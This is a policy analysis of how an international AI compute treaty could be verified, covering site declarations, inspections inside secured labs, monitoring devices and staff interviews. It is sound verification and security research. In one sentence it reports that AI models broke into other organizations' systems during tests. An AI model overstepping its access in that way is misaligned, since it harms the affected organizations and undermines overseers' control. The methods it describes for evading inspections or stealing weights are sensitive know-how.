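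Network links are harder to declare safely. A party could get around a cap on site size by connecting several small sites and training one model across them, so the verifier needs to know how much data can flow between sites. But a cable map would show a saboteur where to dig, and a diagram of the connections would show a thief the routes for getting the weights out. Declaring only the maximum data rate would give the verifier what it needs without revealing either.

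Tenants' identities are the hardest field in a site declaration because they are useful to both verifiers and attackers. A verifier who doesn't know the tenants can't tell whether five clusters belong to five companies or to one lab staying below a threshold. But a thief who learns which hall a lab rents knows where to break in. A saboteur might care more about a military tenant, for legal reasons that the March 2026 strikes illustrate. Tenancy arrangements at many sites are secret, though the public already knows that Anthropic uses New Carlisle and OpenAI uses Abilene.

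Declaring whether a site holds model weights would add little to a declaration of its chips. Any site that runs a model for customers must hold that model's weights, so most large sites would have weights to declare. The declaration would be informative mainly for unreleased models, whose weights a thief most wants to find.

The hypothetical compute site could therefore declare its address, its two halls, 150 MW of power, and 60,000 chips of one model and 40,000 of another. It could also declare its owner, its largest tenants, the capacity of its outside network links, and how its computing is divided, for example 30% for training and 70% for running AI models. It would not have to disclose where anything other than the chips is located in the building.

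### What one draft agreement would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025 it published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Training runs for large models already exceed the upper limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

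The draft sets a very low threshold, covering any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single rack of newer chips can exceed that capacity. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each party must find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and give the coalition's technical body a register of them. Under Article V, the register includes location, chip type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and the connections between chips. Each party must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, though it may report an emergency move for safety or security as soon as practicable.

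This register is narrower than the declaration proposed above and has no fields for power, tenants or weights. Other provisions of the draft cover some of the missing information, since they require a party to report a monitored training run before it starts and to let the technical body's staff see the code and data under supervision.

Large data centers can keep their locations and owners. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents must move into larger facilities, where their owners would use them remotely. Article VII requires parties to accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at every declared site. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and a way to switch the chips off remotely. The article allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sites that matter to national security. Scher and colleagues concede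 that other parties might find this unfair.

The anti-concealment obligation in Article X draws on the 1972 treaty on anti-missile defenses. Each party promises "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". A companion clause forbids interfering with those means, and under Article V parties may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to avoid the register. Article X clearly forbids disguising a cooling plant from satellites. But the draft's definition of national technical means also includes cyber and signals collection, so, read literally, a rival could complain that a lab's radio shielding or closed network impeded it. The draft protects only collection that is consistent with international law, which narrows the problem but still leaves much room for dispute.

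Unlike the IAEA, which does not share what it learns with other states, the technical body would pass everything it receives to the two leading powers. Under Article X, it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Every party's register would therefore reach both powers' intelligence services.

The draft also makes the worry about targeting unusually concrete, because Article XII allows parties, as a last resort, to use "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware" against anyone working toward superintelligence. One stated reason for gathering chips together is that consolidated assets are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". The danger to declared sites is partly intentional, because Scher and colleagues expect it to deter cheating. A government might accept this danger if it trusted the others to use Article XII honestly, but otherwise it would see its declaration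 as a list of targets that others had a legal justification to attack.

They also outline a less demanding option, in which the United States and China would first exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would give the location and capacity of data centers but exclude weights and algorithms. This information is close to the first three fields of the declaration above, and a government could agree to share it without accepting Article XII.

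### The strikes of March 1, 2026

Before dawn on March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, suffered damage when a drone landed nearby, according to a company statement reported by Fortune (2026). Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, described the attack as apparently the first deliberate use of air strikes against data centers in a conflict.

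The buildings suffered structural damage and lost power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that six months later Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. According to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, Iran claimed to have hit two Amazon data centers with missiles in the Bahraini towns of Zallaq and Askar, and public satellite images showed damage at both.

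Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from Just Security, says it is unclear how bombing a building could do that. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, but nobody has shown publicly that it used these sites. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether it had. It suggests that Iran also wanted to disrupt daily life and to hurt American companies and the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest.

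Keeping the addresses secret would almost certainly not have helped, because these were large, fixed buildings run by a famous company and Iran had years to find them. On April 3, the Revolutionary Guard threatened OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi in a video that began with a blurred satellite view and switched to sharp footage of the site. The video carried the message "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google" (The Next Web, 2026). By then Iran's target list had grown to 29 technology facilities in four countries, according to a think tank's count cited by Small Wars Journal (2026).

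Cloud companies do not publish who their clients are or where each client's work runs. This secrecy did not prevent the attack, and it gave Iran an excuse. Distance and spare copies helped more, because most customers could resume work in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. Backup copies of a lab's weights would let it recover in the same way, though they would add to the risk of theft.

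### Whether targeting is a reason not to declare

The first reply to the worry that declarations would help attackers pick targets is that large sites cannot be hidden anyway. This is convincing for the location of a 500 MW campus. The equipment an attacker would aim at is also visible. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment saying that destroying some of the chillers can take a data center fully offline, and chillers stand on roofs or beside the building. A declaration that left out wiring plans and guard routes would give a missile planner almost no new information.

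The reply is weaker for medium-sized sites. A 100 MW site can hold about 120,000 H100-equivalents, at about 1,200 per megawatt, and public analysts often miss sites smaller than 100 MW. Intelligence agencies surely do better. Scher and colleagues think these agencies can probably find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and suggest inspecting aluminum smelters, which draw similar amounts of power, in case someone has converted one into a data center. But a poorer state or a terrorist group might rely on public maps, so declarations of medium-sized sites should at least stay confidential. The reply also doesn't address the worry about a complete list.

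The other reply is that states could build AI sites apart from military and general-purpose ones. The law gives this some support. An attacker may strike an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it brings a definite advantage. In case of doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat it as civilian. But the United States and Israel share the view that a military tenant can turn a whole data center into a lawful target, because an attacker cannot bomb one server without damaging those around it. Just Security adds that a site does not become a target merely because it trained a model that soldiers later used elsewhere. A site with a declaration proving it has no military tenant would therefore have a fairly strong claim to protection.

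The draft treaty calls on parties to avoid mixing AI chips with other computers because mixed buildings are harder for inspectors to check, but it notes that separating them may not be worth the inconvenience.

But the law protects a site only from states that respect the law, and the motives that RUSI suggests for the March strikes would apply equally to a purely civilian site. Separation may even make an attack easier to justify. The law requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and if an isolated AI site did run military models, striking it would affect fewer banks and hospitals. A state that fears its rival's AI would also have no doubt about the building's purpose. Separation helps somewhat by removing the excuse of military tenants, but a government that relied on it for protection would still want air defenses, whose positions it need not declare.

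### Small and rented clusters

Most of this changes when the cluster is small. The times below come from Scher and colleagues and assume fast 8-bit arithmetic. The power figures use the same 1.5 kW per chip as the hypothetical site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach the banned 10^24 operations | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 28 hours | Probably easy |
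| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 150 kW | 4 months | Difficult |
| 16 | 24 kW | 2 years | Very difficult |

The problem is the third row, because a thousand chips can break the limit in under two weeks and fit in an ordinary commercial building. Satellites are of little use for finding such a site, so the verifier depends on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. Because the site is hard to find, a declared address would be new information to both the verifier and an attacker.

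Saboteurs would seldom bother with a site that holds only sixteen H100s, but thieves might. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, barely enough to load a model with a trillion one-byte weights. A copy of a leading lab's model could therefore sit in a rented room with an ordinary lock, protected mainly by its secret location. For small clusters, a party could declare the number of chips and the city, and give the address only when the verifier picks that cluster for inspection. The party could submit the full list of addresses in a sealed declaration beforehand, so that it could not change them later.

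Moving the small clusters into larger facilities, as the draft treaty proposes, would leave fewer sites to guard, but each site would hold more worth stealing. Owners who had kept their chips in a locked room would also have to reach them over a network, which a lab aiming for SL5 could not accept for its best models.

Renting creates a different problem because all the chips can be declared without revealing who uses them. A lab could rent 200 chips from each of five cloud companies, and a register of addresses would not connect the contracts. Training one model across five sites is slow and difficult, but cloud customers can also move their work between sites within days, so a quarterly list of tenants would go out of date.

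Adding up each tenant's computing use would make more sense. On the draft's assumptions, 10^24 operations take about 280,000 chip-hours, whether on 1,000 chips for 12 days or 100 chips for four months. Cloud companies already meter this use for billing. They could report any tenant whose total passed a set share of that figure, and the verifier could then ask the tenant what it had used the chips for. Many of those tenants would be running chatbots. The report would name the tenant but not the building, so a thief who obtained it would still have to find out where the weights were kept.

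## Foreign inspectors inside a lab secured to classified standards

A declaration that a hall holds 60,000 chips gives little assurance until someone counts them. If the lab has built the hall to the SL5 draft, a foreign inspector will be entering a room designed to keep out foreign intelligence services. The lab would have grounds to suspect the inspector of spying, since the CIA infiltrated inspection teams in Iraq.

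### What the SL5 draft lets a visitor do

Thiergart and colleagues call the shielded rooms Red Zones. Only custodians, the employees in the top vetting tier, may enter without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Anyone else, including visiting vendors and employees one tier below, must stay with a custodian while the lab logs everything they do. An inspector could enter under the same rules as a visiting repair technician.

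The lab therefore doesn't have to vet the inspector, though other rules cause more trouble. It probably couldn't vet one anyway, because the draft lists screening non-American staff as an open question, and an official of a rival state would be much harder to check.

| Rule in the draft | What an inspector wants | Do they fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A custodian stays with every visitor | To choose where to go and when | Yes, if escorts may not delay the team |
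| The lab logs all visitors' activities | To keep a possible cheater from learning the tests | Partly, since the log shows which checks inspectors rely on |
| No wireless devices, cameras or microphones | Photographs and a radio link to colleagues | Not without an exception |
| Only tested and signed code near the weights | To run their own software | Only if the lab tests and signs it first |
| No outside connections | Live readings sent home | No, but a short result on paper would do |
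| Chips can prove their identity and settings to outsiders | The same thing | Yes |

The escort rule puts inspectors in contact with custodians, the people a spy would most want to meet. Six inspectors split into three pairs would need up to six custodians for the day. A lab could instead vet a few guards to the top tier to serve as escorts, without giving them any access to the weights.

The rule on code is harder to get around. An inspector could submit a program weeks ahead, but the lab would read it and learn what it looks for. The draft also bans interactive coding in the weight enclaves, so an inspector who noticed something odd could not follow up with a new query. The wider closed network lets experiments run in confined machines without full human review of their code, so some checks could run there, but they would not have access to the weights.

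The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own racks. The choice greatly affects how much risk inspections pose to the weights. If the weights have their own room, inspectors can walk through the rest of the site with little risk to the weights, but if the enclave is a group of racks in the middle of a hall, inspectors will be near the weights whenever they inspect the hall.

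A lab could grant an exception for each "no" in the table, but RAND's 2024 report warns that special access granted for compliance purposes is a weak point. An attacker who can't smuggle a radio past the guards may be able to tamper with a device the guards have orders to let through, or recruit the person carrying it. Exceptions would have to be few and expire at the end of the visit.

### If the government classifies the site

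Once a government formally classifies the weights or the building, the lab's security chief can no longer grant exceptions alone. A US Defense Department checklist, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026), shows the kind of conditions that can apply. Local foreign nationals whom the department hires overseas may see classified information only if national disclosure policy permits it, the agreement governing US forces in that country allows it, and they have passed a background investigation. They get only the minimum access their work requires.

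A related entry, STIG Viewer's *Foreign National (FN) Administrative Controls* (2025), tells sites to write down what foreign employees and partners may see and where they may go. Staff should know how to recognize foreign nationals, for example by their badges, and how to clear a work area of secrets before they enter.

These rules cover people who work for or with the United States, so a Chinese treaty inspector would be a harder case, but the rules do suggest what an AI agreement would need. The US government would have to decide which facts foreign inspectors may learn, such as the number of racks in a hall, and the treaty could provide the legal basis for access. No American agency could properly investigate a serving Chinese official, so instead of a background check, the United States would need the right to reject named inspectors.

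The law does not rule out foreign visitors even at very secret sites. *DoDM 5205.07* (2025), the US Department of Defense's manual for programs with tighter controls than ordinary classified work, has a section on visits by foreign nationals. It would be simplest to declassify the few facts that inspectors come to check and cover the rest. A government that meant to cheat could classify whatever it wanted to hide, so the treaty would need a rule against that.

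### How chemical weapons inspectors get in

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has such a rule because its members expected inspections at military bases and chemical companies with legitimate secrets. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, any member can ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, declared or not. Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the procedure.

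The inspectors work for the convention's organization, and none may be a national of the accusing or the accused state. The accusing state sends an observer, who may stay in touch with its embassy throughout the inspection. If the United States and China adopted this arrangement, neither would have to admit the other's inspectors, though each would still have to deal with the other's observer at its gates.

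| Latest time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the team lands | The inspected state learns which site the team will visit |
| 12 hours after landing | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 hours after landing | The team reaches the edge of the site |
| 72 hours after that | Talks about the exact boundary end |
| 108 hours after landing | The team gets access inside the boundary |
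| 84 hours of inspection | The team leaves, unless the state agrees to more time |

Inspectors may wait up to five days for access after the minimum notice. Most declared facilities must grant access sooner. The team must reach the boundary there within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing and discussion before entry may take no more than three hours.

A five-day wait is tolerable for chemical weapons, which are hard to remove without trace, and inspectors can take air and soil samples at the boundary in the meantime. It would also be tolerable for counting AI chips, because moving thousands of them takes trucks. But the hypothetical compute site could finish a large training run in less than five days, and the lab could delete the records before inspectors entered.

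The exit checks have a similar limitation. Inspectors may examine vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. That should stop anyone from removing a reactor vessel, but it would not stop an employee from leaving with an undeclared model on a portable drive.

Once inside, the team works under managed access. The host may remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. Chemical inspectors can accept the annex's provision for shrouding computers. AI inspectors would need to see the computers, so an AI treaty would need a different list of what the host may shroud, perhaps limited to screens, cable labels and control panels.

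Another option is random selective access. The host limits how many buildings the inspectors may enter, and the inspectors choose which. If they may enter five of 20 buildings and the host has hidden something in one of them, they have a 25% chance of choosing that building. The same method can apply to rooms or containers inside a building.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host that covers something or closes it off from inspectors must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that it is unconnected to the suspected violation. The host might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may protect its national security, but it may not use that right to conceal a breach. Inspectors cannot force their way in, so the main penalty for refusing access is their report, which must assess how much access and cooperation they received.

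States have rehearsed these procedures, but none requested a real challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The rules are therefore stronger evidence of what many governments were willing to sign than of what a government would do if inspectors arrived at a site it cared about.

### One day in a hall with 1,000 racks

This invented inspection takes place in the larger hall of the hypothetical compute site, which has 60,000 chips in 1,000 racks of 60. A few dozen of the racks form a weight enclave. The parties have already agreed on the boundary and the equipment, so the inspection needs only a day. The host learns of it at seven in the evening, and its guards start recording every truck that leaves.

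Six inspectors from third countries, whom the host approved months ago, arrive at seven the next morning. They leave their phones and watches in lockers and unpack tape measures, flashlights, paper forms, three ten-sided dice and two current meters with no radio or memory. The host compares each item with an agreed description and may turn away anything that doesn't match. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* give a host this right at the point of entry.

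After a briefing, the inspectors walk along all 50 rows and count the racks. This takes under an hour and reveals any gaps or extra cabinets, but it doesn't show what the cabinets contain. The host could have moved the chips from some of them to a secret site and left the lights on. To find out, the inspectors open a random sample. If D of the N racks are wrong and they open n, the chance of finding at least one wrong rack is:

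P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every opened rack is in order. The table gives the number of racks inspectors must open for a 95% chance of opening at least one wrong rack. It also shows how long the chips in the wrong racks, if each performs like an H100, would take to reach 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

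| Wrong racks out of 1,000 | Chips in them | Time to 10^24 operations | Racks to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,000 | 2 days | 29 |
| 50 | 3,000 | 4 days | 57 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 10 days | 138 |
| 10 | 600 | 19 days | 258 |
| 1 | 60 | 6 months | 950 |

At ten minutes a rack, three pairs of inspectors can open 57 racks in a little over three hours, but opening 258 would take more than 14 hours. One day is therefore enough to find out whether 5% of the racks are empty, but not whether 1% are. A single visit that samples 57 racks has about a 45% chance of finding at least one of ten empty racks, and four such visits raise this to about 90% if the racks stay empty.

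To find undeclared racks, inspectors need a separate random sample of the cabinets on the floor, because a sample drawn from the declaration can't include them. Suppose the hall has 1,050 cabinets, 50 of which are undeclared racks of AI chips that the host passes off as ordinary storage. Inspectors would have to open 60 cabinets at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of those racks.

For the main draw, the inspectors roll the three dice and read them as a number from 000 to 999. Neither side can steer the result, and neither has to trust the other's computer. A host employee opens the chosen rack, and the inspectors count the chips and compare serial numbers with the declaration. Nobody can read weights by looking at a server, which limits the risk, although an inspector might still carry away some know-how.

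Random selection will eventually pick a rack in the weight enclave, and the host will refuse to open it. The duty to offer other proof matters here because a host that could exempt 50 racks without it could cheat by exempting the 50 empty ones, and inspecting a sample of the others would not reveal them. The host could let inspectors clip a meter around the rack's power cable, since a full rack draws about 90 kilowatts at full load and an empty one draws almost nothing. A cheater could fake the reading with a large heater, so the parties would still need to keep refusals rare.

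In the afternoon the inspectors look for undeclared rooms. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a data center's design during construction, as inspectors do at nuclear plants, because hidden rooms are easiest to spot then. In a finished building, inspectors can measure the walls inside and out and look for space missing from the drawings. Fifty hidden racks would need around 150 square meters, including aisles, and 4.5 megawatts of power, which is 5% of what the declared racks use. Inspectors could detect that extra power by comparing the main electricity meter with the supply to the racks. They could also follow the pipes needed to carry away the extra heat.

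Chemical weapons inspectors end a visit by giving the host their preliminary findings in writing, with a list of all the samples, papers and data they are taking away, and the host countersigns. If they want a photograph, the host takes it and each side keeps a copy. AI inspectors in a Red Zone, where cameras are banned, would have to use sketches instead.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives inspectors the same inviolability as diplomats, covering both their persons and their papers. Model weights can fit on a device the size of a fingernail, so a lab would be unlikely to accept inspectors it could not search. An AI agreement would need its own rule, under which inspectors could consent to a search, write only on numbered forms and leave their meters behind.

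In a day, inspectors can get a good idea of how many chips a data hall contains. To learn how the chips have been used since the last visit, they would need equipment that stays in the building between visits.

### A box that neither side trusts

Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device that could do this. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between servers or between individual chips. Analog sensors would measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. A verifier could compare this data with the work the lab has declared. If a training run should have taken six days but the chips ran at full power for nine, the lab would have to explain the extra three days.

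As with the sealed equipment at nuclear plants, the host would fear that the device contained hidden electronics for spying or sabotage, and the verifier would fear that the host could alter it after the inspectors left.

To reassure the host, Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same device design, keep it as simple as possible and publish it. The host could watch the devices being made and assembled, scan the finished ones and take apart a random few. It could also cut them off from the internet, which would make it hard for the devices to send secrets out and for the verifier to send a sabotage command to all of them at once. To reassure the verifier, the devices could use parts from suppliers it trusts and have cases that would reveal tampering. Inspectors would open a random sample of the cases on later visits. Baker and colleagues admit that these precautions would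 be difficult.

Random checks protect the verifier better than the host. If one of 40 sensors contains a spying circuit and the host takes ten apart, the host has a 25% chance of finding the circuit. If five sensors contain one, the chance of finding at least one is about 78%, but a spy may need only one to go unnoticed. A host that wanted to hide the use of 50 racks might have to falsify dozens of readings, which gives the verifier many chances to catch it. The host should therefore rely more on cutting off the sensors' communications and never letting them leave the site than on taking them apart.

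The computers that analyze the readings raise the same fears. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" away from the site. The verifier would supply and operate the machines, and people the host trusts would control the surrounding room. They could block radio signals, check the operators as they leave and limit how much information gets out.

The SL5 draft makes network taps especially hard to use. It requires chips in the weight enclaves to encrypt everything they send each other, so a tap would record unreadable data unless the lab shared the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the keys only to chips that the host oversees. The traffic is also sensitive because it can include the weights. Each second, a tap on the fastest links would record about a terabyte, which is the size of a very large model's weights. No one has yet worked out how to prove from the recorded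 traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code.

Power sensors reveal less to both the verifier and a thief. But the SL5 draft calls for equipment that prevents outsiders from analyzing a site's power lines, and a very precise sensor could leak the same information. An hourly power total for each rack would probably be safe, although it would miss small violations. A sensor on every chip would be more accurate, but the parties would have to build and install millions of them.

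The lab could avoid attaching a box if the chips kept signed records of their own work. Security and verification requirements overlap most for this method, since Thiergart and colleagues also want chips that have a permanent identity, reject unsigned firmware and can prove what they are running. They note that current chips fall short, partly because their makers don't design them to resist physical attacks.

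Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If existing chips were unfit, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust chips designed by an American company to report accurately on an American lab.

### What the European Commission can demand

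A foreign authority already has the legal right to examine American labs' models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the European Commission evaluate a model if the information a company has supplied is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate serious risks at EU level. The Commission can send independent experts and request access through an API (an interface that lets outside software query a model) or other technical means, including source code. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that a draft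 of the detailed rules also listed the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model.

So far the Commission has publicly used only its power to request information. It did so after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The office's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Among other things, the office asked whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

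In early December, a spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during testing.

The European Commission's powers show that labs can be legally required to open their models to foreign officials. But the Commission can threaten to restrict sales in a large market, which a treaty inspector might not be able to do. The Commission also isn't a rival military power, so a lab has less reason to suspect the Commission's experts of wanting to steal the weights.

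Access through an API would not work at an SL5 site, because the draft forbids the connection. If a lab kept its best model on a closed network, the Commission's experts would have to travel there, leave their phones at the door and test the model with code the lab had already approved.

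## Whether staff names must be disclosed

AI labs publish many of their employees' names themselves. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. Spies and treaty inspectors can both start with these lists to find out who builds models at a leading lab. The dispute over names is mostly about details the lists leave out, such as who can copy the weights, who runs the computing cluster at night, and who has relatives in the attacker's country.

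### What a spy gains from a name

According to RAND, recruiters usually begin by looking for people who have access and some weakness, often at conferences or online. They can hide which country they work for and fit their story to the target's beliefs. For example, they might invite an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast to help slow it down. They can also ask for a small favor, such as a copy of one file, and then threaten to report the employee for it. Recruiters can also threaten the target's friends and family. RAND cites an accusation that Russia tried to make Ukrainian intelligence officers spy for it by threatening to kill their families.

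A personnel file is far more useful for all of this than a bare name. Hackers based in China broke into the US government's personnel office using a password or similar credential stolen from a subcontractor. The attack affected tens of millions of records from the SF-86, the form on which applicants for security clearances describe their relatives, finances and foreign contacts. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to collect a "Private SF-86" from every employee, which would give each lab similar files to protect, but a treaty declaration doesn't have to include anything from them.

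Even without a treaty, a US lab that accepts government help with personnel vetting will presumably have to tell the government who its custodians are. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told US agencies to offer willing AI companies help with security, including such vetting, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Just Security also reports that officials had considered barring foreign employees of American labs from the most advanced models, so some staff may want their nationality kept from the US government as well as from other parties to a treaty.

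### What an inspector gains from a name

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance with an agreement, three of which depend on people: reports from insiders, interviews, and ordinary espionage. All three work because large groups find it hard to keep a secret. They also need no new technology, so states could use them while engineers are still developing secure chips and sensors.

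Baker and colleagues list who would know about each kind of violation. If a lab used a declared cluster for an undeclared training run, the researchers involved would know, as would the officials who ordered it, some of the people who manage the cluster, and anyone who helped fool the sensors. A secret data center would involve many more people, including builders, suppliers, accountants and lawyers.

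To choose whom to interview, an inspector mainly needs to know people's jobs. Suppose that 40 of the 400 staff at the hypothetical compute site operate the cluster, and 10 of those 40 know about a hidden training run. If inspectors interview ten people chosen at random from the whole staff, they have about a 23% chance of meeting someone who knows. If they choose ten at random from the operators, the chance is about 96%. Inspectors can make either selection without knowing names in advance, though a person who knows about the run may still lie about it.

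Names matter more if a treaty limits research itself, because a researcher can change employers and continue the forbidden work. Article IX of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore provides for monitoring the employment of people who used to work on restricted topics. It also allows interviews with them and allows auditors from the United States and China inside selected organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They cite as a precedent a center founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

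Nobody could track researchers this way with job titles alone. But many researchers have already put their names on papers, so a list of them would expose less than a list of custodians would.

### Private interviews in Iraq

On November 8, 2002, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which gave weapons inspectors in Iraq unusually strong rights to identify and interview people. Iraq had to name everyone who worked, or had worked, on its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs. Inspectors could interview anyone in private, wherever they chose, and could take interviewees and their families abroad for the interviews.

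Hans Blix, who led the inspections of Iraq's non-nuclear weapons programs, told the Security Council on January 27, 2003 that Iraq had supplied about 400 names of people in those programs and later added about 80. The inspectors already knew of more than 3,500 from documents and earlier interviews, and only these records showed them that Iraq's list was incomplete. An AI verifier would have no such records. Baker and colleagues suggest checking staff lists against publications and social media, and asking people questions that only someone in their supposed job could answer.

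By late January the inspectors had asked 11 people for private interviews, and each insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the government's own monitoring office. Blix suggested that the interviewees might want evidence that they had said nothing the authorities disliked. By March 7 the inspectors had asked 38 people, and 10 had accepted their terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix still thought it was hard to rule out pressure on interviewees inside Iraq and planned to request interviews abroad, but the inspectors left on March 18 and the invasion began within days.

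The scientists' reluctance, like Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s, was a misleading sign, since American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The scientists had reason to be afraid whatever they knew. Moving a scientist abroad with a spouse and children would still have left parents, siblings and cousins within the government's reach.

Under Scher and colleagues' Article IX, a researcher's home state may oversee interviews "to ensure no misconduct". The aim is reasonable, since an interviewer could try to recruit the researcher, but an official in the room would inhibit an honest witness much as the Iraqi officials did. Baker and colleagues offer a better safeguard, in which the parties agree in advance what the interviewer may ask, and employees can tell their employer afterwards if the interviewer pressed them for anything else.

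### The killing of Iranian scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four men: the physicist Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, the nuclear engineer Majid Shahriari, the electrical engineer Darioush Rezaeinejad, and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a manager at the Natanz enrichment plant. Fereydoon Abbasi, another nuclear scientist, survived a bombing on the day Shahriari died. In November 2020, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments considered the leader of Iran's past weapons work, died in an ambush east of Tehran. Iran blamed Israel for these attacks, which Israel has not formally acknowledged. In June 2025, Israel announced that it had killed nine nuclear scientists, including Abbasi, in the opening strikes of its war with Iran, and later gave a higher number. Some of the scientists died at home with members of their families.

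Iran has long complained that international bodies exposed its scientists. After Ahmadi Roshan was killed, an Iranian diplomat told the Security Council that the killers had probably used its sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews to choose their targets, and that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met the agency's inspectors. In June 2025, Iranian media claimed that secret documents showed the agency had passed scientists' names to Israel.

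Part of this complaint is true. Security Council Resolution 1747, from March 2007, publicly named Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi and described their jobs. It also recorded that the IAEA had asked to interview Fakhrizadeh and that Iran had refused. But the four men killed between 2010 and 2012 were not on the UN's lists, and nobody has publicly shown that the IAEA gave any of their names to the killers. Israel also had its own sources, including an archive of nuclear documents that its agents stole from Tehran in 2018.

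Even an unproven suspicion can damage verification. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law that required security for its nuclear sites and scientists. *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (Associated Press, June 2026) reported that the agency had no information on Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The bombing and the broader conflict probably mattered more than the fear for scientists, but that fear gave Iran an argument other governments could understand.

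That fear now extends to AI. Press TV's *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France* (2026) presented the death of a young researcher, Ali Ehsanian, as part of Israel's campaign against Iranian science. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, and its accusation does not prove that anyone killed him.

To kill someone, an attacker also needs to know where the person will be. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reports that a strike on a meeting of senior officials killed Iran's supreme leader in the first hour of the war that began in February 2026. The leader's name was already public, but the time and place of the meeting should have been secret. An interview timetable showing which AI researchers will visit which office on Tuesday morning would be similarly sensitive, and inspectors should destroy it after use.

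### When secrecy rules silence insiders

Some security rules designed to stop spies would also stop an employee from reporting a violation. The SL5 draft requires all staff to sign non-disclosure agreements. Unless the lab makes an exception, employees in the upper tiers would also have to tell the lab about any conversation with a treaty inspector, because it counts as a foreign contact.

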